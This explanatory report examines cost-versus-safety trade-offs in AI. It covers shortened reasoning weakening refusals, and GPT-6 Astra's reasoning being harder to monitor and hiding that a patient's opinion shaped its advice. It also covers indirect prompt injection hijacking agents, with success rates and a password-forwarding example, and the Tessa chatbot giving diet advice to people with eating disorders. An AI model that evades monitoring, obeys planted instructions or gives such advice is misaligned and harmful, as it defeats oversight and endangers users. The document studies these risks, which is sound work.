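A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Every token uses computing power and lengthens the user's wait, and customers who pay by the token usually pay the output price for reasoning. Extra chips let a developer serve more users at once but do much less to speed up a single chain of thought.

Chains of reasoning can be very long. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen3-8B averaged about 13,800 tokens per problem on a set of competition maths problems. Reasoning of that length would cost about 14 cents at GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, and would take more than four and a half minutes at 50 tokens a second.

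The easiest way to shorten reasoning is to ask for less of it, through an effort setting or an instruction. Developers can also reward a model during training for short solutions, cut tokens that contribute little, or merge the model's weights with those of a model that answers directly. A more capable model may also need fewer written steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 flagship took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of computer-use tasks, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, OpenAI promoted the next generation in November as giving better results "with fewer output tokens".

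### Refusals after shortening

Zeng and colleagues compared six open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models altered to reason less. Their main safety test gives each model 400 harmful requests and uses a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to judge whether each answer is safe. A second test gives the model 176 harmful multi-step tasks to carry out as an agent and measures how much of them it completes. They tried the widest range of methods for reducing reasoning on Qwen3-8B.

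| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe answers to harmful requests | Average length on those requests | Harmful agent tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.8% | 682 tokens | 55.5% |
| L1-Exact (trained to reason to a set length) | 58.8% | 553 tokens | 61.7% |
| L1-Max (trained to stay under a set length) | 58.0% | 505 tokens | 61.3% |
| Instruction to "be concise" | 63.0% | 880 tokens | 52.0% |
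| TokenSkip (cuts out tokens) | 65.3% | 500 tokens | 54.3% |
| Trained on pairs in which the better answer is also shorter | 65.0% | 648 tokens | 55.4% |

Only the two L1 versions show a clear loss. By the formula used earlier for refusal tests, 400 requests are just enough to detect a fall of 10 points reliably, but detecting the last version's fall of 3.8 points would take about 2,400. The L1 versions also became more willing or able to carry out harmful agent tasks. But L1-Exact's score on a general knowledge test in 29 languages rose by 2.3 points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have seen an improvement.

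L1-Max and TokenSkip wrote almost equally short answers to the harmful requests, yet L1-Max lost 10.8 points and TokenSkip 3.5, so the number of tokens saved doesn't determine the loss. The instruction to be concise made answers 29 percent longer on this test, and it also lengthened them in the other two models that received it. The 5.8-point fall under that instruction could be chance, and shorter reasoning can't have caused it, since the answers got longer.

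Results from the other models are just as mixed. Zeng and colleagues tested five merged versions of a DeepSeek model. The version with the shortest answers cut the average length from 1,378 tokens to 224, and its share of safe answers rose slightly, from 71.5 to 75.2 percent. Three of the others lost 7 to 9.5 points, although their answers were longer. Training the same DeepSeek model on pairs with short, good answers raised its score to 82.2 percent and cut the length by almost three quarters. But when QwQ-32B-Preview, the largest model in the study, was trained to give answers half as long, its share of safe answers fell from 64.2 to 54.2 percent.

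Shortening a model's reasoning can also make it more likely to invent an answer. Zeng and colleagues gave models questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, and measured how often they responded that the text didn't contain the answer. L1-Exact, a method for shortening reasoning, reduced how often this happened from 51.0 to 34.6 percent in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but increased it from 75.8 to 79.0 percent in Qwen3-8B.

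To compare methods across models, Zeng and colleagues combine safety and length in one score:

*E* = (safety after / safety before)² × √(length before / length after).

A score above 1 counts as a net benefit. QwQ-32B-Preview scores 1.02 on harmful requests, which Zeng and colleagues tentatively call favourable, although the model lost 10 points of safety. L1-Exact also lost 10 points on Qwen3-8B but scores 0.81. Most of the difference comes from QwQ-32B-Preview's larger saving in tokens. The score lets token savings offset extra harmful answers, and two exponents that the researchers chose determine how much weight each gets. The ranking of methods on Qwen3-8B stayed stable when they tried other exponents, but no choice of exponents can establish how much extra harm a developer should accept to save a token.

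Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the losses but tested neither. Retraining a model to be brief may overwrite some of its safety training, or a shorter chain of thought may leave the model less room to detect harmful requests. The second explanation can't fully account for the losses, since the merged DeepSeek model did well with reasoning a sixth of the original length. Their results fit the first explanation better because the outcome depended heavily on how they shortened the reasoning.

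Llama Guard, the judge, is another source of error. Its verdicts matched human labels on 90 percent of a sample of 513 answers. It marked safe answers as unsafe about as often as it marked unsafe answers as safe, so the overall rates should be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

### Failed attempts that look like refusals

A better safety score may only reflect lost ability, as with pruned models. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three reasoning models by compressing their weights or cache. The study left the length of the reasoning alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of shorter reasoning. But shorter reasoning can also reduce a model's ability, so a better safety score could be misread in the same way.

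The safety tests used two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts designed for reasoning models, with GPT-4o rating the harmfulness of the answers on a six-point scale. Two sets of maths problems tested reasoning. The biggest apparent gains in safety came from discarding most of the cache. When a method called SnapKV was applied to an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, the model's harmfulness score on one jailbreak set fell from 2.92 to 0.78, but its success rate on competition maths also fell, from 47 to 20 percent.

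Yang and colleagues then divided the harmless answers into refusals and failed attempts. Compression rarely increased refusals. Compressing the cache even made them less common, while failed attempts rose sharply. The model still tried to comply but could no longer produce anything useful to an attacker. Such a model is less dangerous for now, but a user who retries or supplies the missing steps may still get the harmful answer.

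Compressing the weights of the third model, QwQ-32B, had a different effect. The model got slightly better at one of the maths sets, made fewer failed attempts and mostly became a little more harmful, which still fits the idea that harmfulness rises and falls with ability. A 4-bit version of the Llama-based model fits less well. Its success rate on competition maths dropped to 27 percent, and its harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.10 on one jailbreak set but rose from 2.92 to 3.54 on the other.

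In Yang and colleagues' own comparison, SnapKV more than doubled the rate of failed attempts in two non-reasoning models, from 10.5 to 26.4 percent in one and from 8.2 to 21.0 percent in the other. This weakens their claim that the rise in failed attempts occurs only in reasoning models.

Nobody has made the same division for models with shortened reasoning. Doing so would help explain why Qwen3-8B, when told to be concise, gave more unsafe answers but completed fewer harmful agent tasks. Zeng and colleagues left the smaller models out of the agent test because those models tend to score near zero for lack of ability.

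### The monitorability tax

Besides weakening refusals, shorter reasoning can make it harder for a developer to tell when a model cheats on a task or lets a user's opinion sway its advice. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another model, can predict such behaviour from what the model writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured it with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. The score is the share of cases of the behaviour that the observer flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears, so an observer that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.72.

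Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Reading the chain of thought also worked much better in almost every test than looking only at actions and final answers. So developers who lower reasoning effort usually lose some ability to see what the model is doing, even if the answers are just as good.

OpenAI then tested whether a small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly. A large model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text, but a small model may make poorer use of its chain of thought. OpenAI trained a family of models whose computing for pretraining (initial training) varied by a factor of about 100. It gave them all the same further training on maths, science and coding, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort.

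OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort was generally easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model at low effort. It compared the models at equal capability because, at the same effort, the larger model would also be more capable. It measured capability as the average pass rate on three sets of science, maths and programming problems, and interpolated between measured settings where no two matched exactly.

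OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the additional computing that this extra visibility requires and the small loss of capability compared with spending that computing on the larger model. To see how the two are related, suppose, with invented numbers, that each token takes 10 units of computing on the large model and 1 on the small one.

| Choice | Tokens written | Computing used | Problems solved |
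| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model, brief reasoning | 500 | 5,000 | 70% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70% |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 | 73% |

A developer that moves from the large model with brief reasoning to the small model uses twice as much computing and solves the same number of problems. If it was willing to use 10,000 units of computing anyway, it gives up 3 percentage points of capability. In return, it has 10,000 tokens of reasoning to inspect.

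Users would also wait longer. Even if the small model in the example writes five times as fast, its answer takes four times as long as the large model's brief one. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, a serious omission because slow answers were reportedly one reason the company withdrew ChatGPT's router.

OpenAI also trained only one model of each size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between training runs, and the medium-sized model's results differed noticeably from the pattern in the other sizes. Because the capability tests resembled the training tasks, they may not show how the models compare on less familiar work. There, a small model might not match the large one however long it reasons, and the tax would be higher.

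For some customers, the tax could even be negative. At list prices, 20 tokens from GPT-6 Luna cost the same as one from GPT-6 Sol. Where Luna with long reasoning does a task as well as Sol with short reasoning, the cheaper choice might also be easier to monitor. However, OpenAI ran its experiment on models trained for the purpose, so it is unclear whether the result holds for Luna and Sol.

In preliminary results, OpenAI also found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer made the model easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. The developer pays for these questions only when it wants to inspect an answer.

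### Astra's shorter reasoning

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results from an updated version of the December evaluations. In tests that did not encourage concealment, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer.

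OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence an observer needs. Astra also wrote nothing, or almost nothing, more often than Sol did. The difference was especially large at medium effort because Astra writes much less than Sol there. Astra therefore looks worse when the two are compared at the same effort setting than at the same length, but users choose settings, so comparing by setting is closer to actual use.

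In a test of destructive actions and another of health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it reasoned at length, so the length of its reasoning doesn't fully explain the difficulty. The health test adds a patient's opinion to the question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the written reasoning appeared to justify them independently, so a reader could not easily tell that the patient had influenced the advice.

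Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from its actions and final answers alone. Some of this was real progress, since in two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged using the added information. But an observer that could see everything, including the reasoning, still generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was the observer for both models, which may have helped it read reasoning like its own.

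The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI caused the decline in Astra's monitorability by trying to save tokens. The company was still investigating, and found that the changes coincided with a greater ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Writing less reasoning makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but also harder to oversee.

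OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This evidence is weaker to the extent that the flags depend on the model's written reasoning, because a model that writes less could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher quoted by The Stack, was "deeply worried" by the trend and said there was no good substitute for monitoring the chain of thought. His colleague Micah Carroll called for developers to agree on limits to avoid a race to the bottom.

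OpenAI promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it gave no figure for that limit. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. The study relied on two indirect measures, including how much a model can do without written reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

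### What the 20 percent is a share of

Monitoring also takes compute. In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI extended the monitoring of its training and testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", varying substantially between workloads.

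The 20 percent figure therefore applies to only part of OpenAI's computing. At the time, the new requirement covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools, along with all other tool use by Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the 20 percent as an extra burden on aspects of training. Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) was closer, since it applied the figure to the cost of whatever the system covers.

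Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a training run's total computing than to its inference, because training involves more than inference. Suppose a run uses 100 units of computing, 70 to generate the model's attempts at tasks and 30 to update its weights. Monitoring all the attempts adds 20 percent of 70, or 14 units, so the run uses 14 percent more computing. If runs like this make up a quarter of a company's computing and it monitors nothing else, its total computing rises by only 3.5 percent.

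When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. It described the computing cost as significant but gave no percentage. The August estimate came from training and evaluation, so it may not apply to customer use. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the August system. If it also does not bill them for the September system, the cost of monitoring reduces OpenAI's margin.

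A developer that pays for monitoring can recover the money by making its model write less. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of inference and both costs are proportional to the number of tokens, cutting the tokens by a sixth returns the total to what it was before monitoring. But by OpenAI's measurements, shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor.

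## Cheaper open-weight models as agents

A firm that builds an agent on another developer's model can also cut its bill by switching to a cheaper one. Agents send their models a lot of text, so during a price war, open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Z.ai can look like an easy way to save money. The firm can rent such a model from a host, which may have altered it, or run it on its own servers. If the firm runs the model itself, it also has to supply any filters and monitoring that the developer of a closed model would have included.

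An agent reads material its user didn't write, such as emails and web pages, and acts with the user's permissions. Resistance to instructions planted in that material is therefore one of the most important things a firm can lose by switching to a cheaper open-weight model.

### How agent hijacking works

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, planted instructions cause an agent to do an attacker's task instead of its user's. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one of the emails might tell the agent to forward the user's passwords. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that this can work because the model usually receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as a single input, with no clear separation between what it should obey and what it should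 only read. CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A typical test gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated office and hides a malicious task in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. The success rate depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. In a test published in January 2025, the best existing attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for that model, the best of which succeeded 81 percent of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57 percent with one attempt to 80 percent with 25.

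### DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of through the company's service. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

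Whether a firm should switch to a cheaper model depends on the attack success rates themselves, not just the ratio between them. Suppose the cheaper model saves 10 cents per task, one task in 10,000 contains planted instructions, and a successful hijacking costs $5,000. If attacks succeed 1 percent of the time against the expensive model and 12 percent against the cheap one, switching adds 5.5 cents of expected harm per task and still saves money. If the rates are 5 and 60 percent, the ratio is the same, but switching adds 27.5 cents of expected harm and loses money.

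The results for a newer Chinese model were much better. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The hijacking test used four malicious tasks, each hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and combination, the testers chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

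CAISI also used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This second test covered only one malicious task hidden in one place, with five runs, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The result with public attacks could also overstate the model's robustness, because developers can train their models against known attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted known attacks fairly well, but it did worse against new ones that testers wrote for it.

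CAISI tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the safeguards their developers apply for public use. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without added safeguards, as a firm would have them after downloading the weights. The comparison is fair as a measure of what customers get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

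Z.ai had published no agent-security results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, apparently the same precision Z.ai uses to serve the model, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's capability scores.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking but did not do as well on every safety-relevant capability. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but as an agent it refused none of ten tasks that required developing a working exploit. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models. GLM-5.2 may therefore be acceptable to a firm worried about outsiders misleading its agent, but it may not suit a firm worried about misuse by its own users.

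### Price per token and cost per task

A firm pays for tokens but wants finished tasks, and models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. If the firm can recognise a failure and try again, the average cost of a finished task is

*C* = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃) / *q*,

where *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens per attempt, the *p*s are their prices, and *q* is the share of attempts that succeed.

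CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one US model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* explains that CAISI chose a smaller US model to match DeepSeek's performance and acknowledged limits to the comparison. The result shows that a buyer could find a cheaper US model that performed about as well as V3.1, but not that US models in general were cheaper. NIST's heading, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", suggests that more than one was.

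The result had mostly reversed by May 2026, when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The table shows the prices CAISI used, per million tokens.

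| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Neither V4 Pro nor GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper for every kind of token, so which one costs less depends on the task. V4 Pro costs 16 percent more for a single question if each model reads 1,000 tokens of new input and writes 500. An agent that rereads a long conversation might use 50,000 tokens of new input, 1,000,000 of cached input and 20,000 of output, which costs about 17 cents with V4 Pro and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But if V4 Pro needs twice as much output to do the same job, it costs 24 cents, more than GPT-5.4 mini.

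CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so its measure leaves out *q*, the success rate. Two models can have the same cost per solved task by this measure even if one fails twice as often and the firm pays for those failures. This is less of a problem for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar overall scores, than it would be for a cheap model and a flagship.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at about a seventeenth of the input price and a seventh of the output price that CAISI had used for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May, though DeepSeek may have changed its prices by then. A firm that chose a Chinese open-weight model in the spring to save money may have had a cheaper American option by the autumn, if Luna was good enough for its tasks.

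### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents work by looking at screenshots and then tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models adapted for this work, ranging from 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. It excluded models such as GPT-5 that were not designed to operate a screen.

The safety test contained misleading pop-ups, ordinary faults such as network failures, and content planted by an adversary. Wu and colleagues recorded how often each agent took the correct action, took the unsafe one, or did something else, and ranked safety by the share of correct actions minus the share of unsafe ones. They tested robustness by measuring how much performance fell when they blurred or cropped the screenshots or added misleading text. For efficiency, they averaged the rankings for time per step and token use, counting output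 tokens three times as much as input tokens, but they did not measure price.

The researchers conclude that greater efficiency often means less safety and robustness. The most efficient agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, ranked 20th for safety and 19th for robustness, and the second most efficient, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, ranked 15th and 13th. But UI-TARS-7B-SFT, which tied for third in efficiency, ranked sixth in both. Across all 22 agents, efficiency has a rank correlation of only about −0.2 with both safety and robustness. With so few agents, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

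The efficiency score has two parts, speed and token use. Speed has a correlation of about −0.4 with safety, while token use has almost none. Speed depends largely on model size, and all six models with at least 32 billion parameters were among the ten safest. So the trade-off, if it is real, seems to come from using a smaller model rather than fewer tokens.

A low safety rank didn't always mean that an agent was easy to mislead. AgentCPM-GUI-8B took the unsafe action 7.0 percent of the time, close to the 6.5 percent for UI-Venus-1.5-8B, which ranked first. The two differed mainly in how often they took the correct action, which was 63 percent of cases for AgentCPM-GUI-8B and 80 percent for UI-Venus-1.5-8B. In most of its remaining cases, AgentCPM-GUI-8B took an action that was neither correct nor the one the trap was designed to cause, which makes it less useful and possibly harmful in other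 ways.

Specialised agents did better than general models. They took the top eight places in the overall ranking and five of the top six for safety, where Z.ai's GLM-4.5V, a general model, came second. Wu and colleagues suggest that general models understand language better and are therefore more likely to notice and follow planted instructions. They did not test this, and it fits poorly with their finding that larger models tend to be safer. Most of the general models came from Alibaba, so the comparison may also partly reflect how that company trains its models.

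Larger models did not always rank higher overall. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B came tenth and the 32-billion-parameter version twelfth. The smaller model ranked 17th for safety and the larger one seventh, but the smaller one did better on efficiency and robustness, which also count towards the overall ranking.

### Testing the link between price and security

CAISI's DeepSeek results are weak evidence that cheap models are insecure, because its hijacking comparison set DeepSeek's models against US frontier models, which differ from them in developer, country, release date and probably spending on safety, as well as in price. CAISI's cost finding also complicates that conclusion. If GPT-5 mini did the same work as V3.1 for 35 percent less, a firm that chose V3.1 to save money got weaker security and paid more than it would have for the American model.

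A large public competition allows better comparisons. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. Participants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker normally would. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

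The comparison that best isolates price is between models that one developer released in the same generation. Attacks succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against the mid-priced Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the three. Cheaper models did worse, but the spread is small compared with the differences between developers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American flagship, failed 8.5 percent of the time, more than six times as often as Haiku. (Haiku and Gemini both reasoned before acting, while Opus and Sonnet did not, so the gap within the Claude family might be larger under equal conditions.)

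Dziemian and colleagues later replayed a selection of up to 2,679 successful attacks against the original models and two others. The table gives the success rates against seven of these models.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Alibaba (China) | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Amazon (US) | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | Closed | 45% |
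| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Moonshot (China) | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Moonshot (China) | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 2.5% |

The open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, but neither openness nor country of origin separates the good results from the bad ones. Release date seems to matter, since Gemini's attack success rate fell by almost two thirds in one generation. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the collection included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Capability was only weakly correlated with the attack success rate in the competition (−0.31, not statistically significant). Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more.

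The competition partly supports CAISI's findings about DeepSeek, since participants hijacked V3.1 in every scenario where they tried to. But it isn't a fully independent replication, because CAISI staff co-wrote the paper, as did employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did best. Meta employees were also co-authors, though, and Amazon helped design the scenarios, and neither company's models stood out. Participants also didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism harder.

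CAISI's mission gives it a reason to choose comparisons that favour American models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, says that the centre will work "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI also published V4 Pro's cost advantage and GLM-5.2's clean record against public attacks, both of which make Chinese models more attractive. Its measurements therefore deserve more trust than the political statements attached to them, and its choice of comparison models deserves the most scrutiny.

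More recent evidence on refusals also suggests that safety work matters more than whether a model's weights are open. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight American model that, according to its developer, needs a third to a quarter of the inference computing of many models in its class. Reflection AI tested 13 models on dangerous biology questions. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent, Beam 64.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 percent. All three are open-weight models, and none of the other ten refused more than 35.9 percent. Beam still answered 97.2 percent of the harmless biology questions, so it wasn't refusing everything. However, these are a developer's results for its own product, and refusing a user's dangerous request is a different capability from ignoring instructions planted by a third party.

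A firm that chooses a more vulnerable model is also exposed to attacks developed against more resistant ones. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against the other models, whereas none of the replayed attacks developed against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Training a model to resist attacks is therefore not enough, and Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted material away from the part of the system that decides on actions. These measures can use up some of the saving from a cheaper model. They also make the agent less useful, since an agent that is barred from sending email to prevent phishing can't reply to its user's email.

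## General-purpose models in place of specialised health tools

A chatbot that can only give prewritten answers is safer but less useful. Its operator can make it more useful by adding a general-purpose model, which can respond to anything, or can drop the specialised tool to save the cost of maintaining it. In 2023, a change of this kind led an American charity's chatbot to give diet advice to people with eating disorders. In 2026, however, general-purpose models answered doctors' questions better than two specialised medical products.

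### Tessa's original script

The chatbot, Tessa, belonged to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that designed it with NEDA's funding, and the company X2AI, now called Cass, supplied the software. Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, with an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers wrote the course's replies themselves. A classifier sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure to help the program choose a reply.

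*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial that compared Tessa with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, worries about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the Tessa group. This is a small effect, meaning that a randomly chosen woman from the Tessa group would have improved more than one from the waiting list about 55 percent of the time. Tessa made no difference to depression or anxiety. But the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the Tessa group. If 80 percent of the waiting list had stayed free, about 90 percent of the Tessa group would have. The trial did not compare Tessa with a human adviser.

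The script did not prevent every harmful exchange. Chan and colleagues reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that Tessa sometimes praised dangerous answers. Asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on their hard work. The program could not detect that this otherwise harmless reply was inappropriate there. The researchers replaced the reply with one thanking the user for thinking about the question, which no longer praised the plan but still didn't address it.

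Repairs like this took little time. The team spent at most 60 hours over six months reading transcripts, plus eight hours in meetings and the time to make the changes. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, it found only a few minor errors.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because it used AI to classify messages. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid, but say the classifier only helped select a prewritten reply, so it could pick the wrong reply but not write a new one.

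### The helpline and the evidence on cost

NEDA had put Tessa on its website in February 2022, alongside a helpline it had run for more than 20 years. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in the year before it closed. Five or six paid staff ran it with two supervisors and, by NEDA's count, 90 to 165 volunteers. On 27 March 2023, staff notified NEDA that their vote to unionise had been certified. Four days later, NEDA told them that it would wind down the helpline, with a "transition to Tessa" around 1 June.

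Tessa could not do the helpline's job because Body Positive was for people at risk of an eating disorder, whereas many callers were already ill and some were suicidal. Chan and colleagues excluded anyone who screened positive for a disorder from their study and gave them information on getting help, including how to reach NEDA's helpline.

NEDA denied that it was replacing people with a chatbot. It told Vice that Tessa was a completely different programme (*Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization*). In June, its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people had conflated two separate decisions. But NEDA had linked them in its March email to volunteers, which announced both the end of the helpline and a "pivot" to AI-assisted technology.

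The evidence that cost was a motive is strongest for the decision to build a chatbot at all. Chan and colleagues chose automation to keep the price down. They write that an earlier version of the course worked better with some human guidance, but that paying for guidance was not a viable way to reach large numbers of people.

The evidence that NEDA closed its helpline to save money is indirect. In its March email, NEDA mentioned rising insurance premiums, which it attributed to new duties to report self-harm and child abuse. Its managers also said that volunteers lacked crisis training, that the helpline could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and that some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer. More staff might have shortened the waits, and the union had asked for adequate staffing and training. NEDA chose not to pay for that, and Thompson later said that limited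 resources forced difficult choices. In Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023), former staff instead present the closure as retaliation for their union vote. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reports that they filed an unfair-labour-practice charge. NEDA denied any connection. None of these accounts includes a figure for NEDA's expected savings.

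There is no comparable evidence that anyone added generative AI to Tessa to save money. Cass, which ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, described the change as an upgrade.

### How the diet advice got in

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing that the helpline was closing. She asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), its advice included losing 1 to 2 pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and running a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The Wall Street Journal, which reviewed screenshots of the 35-minute exchange, reported that Tessa also recommended that she count calories and weigh herself every day.

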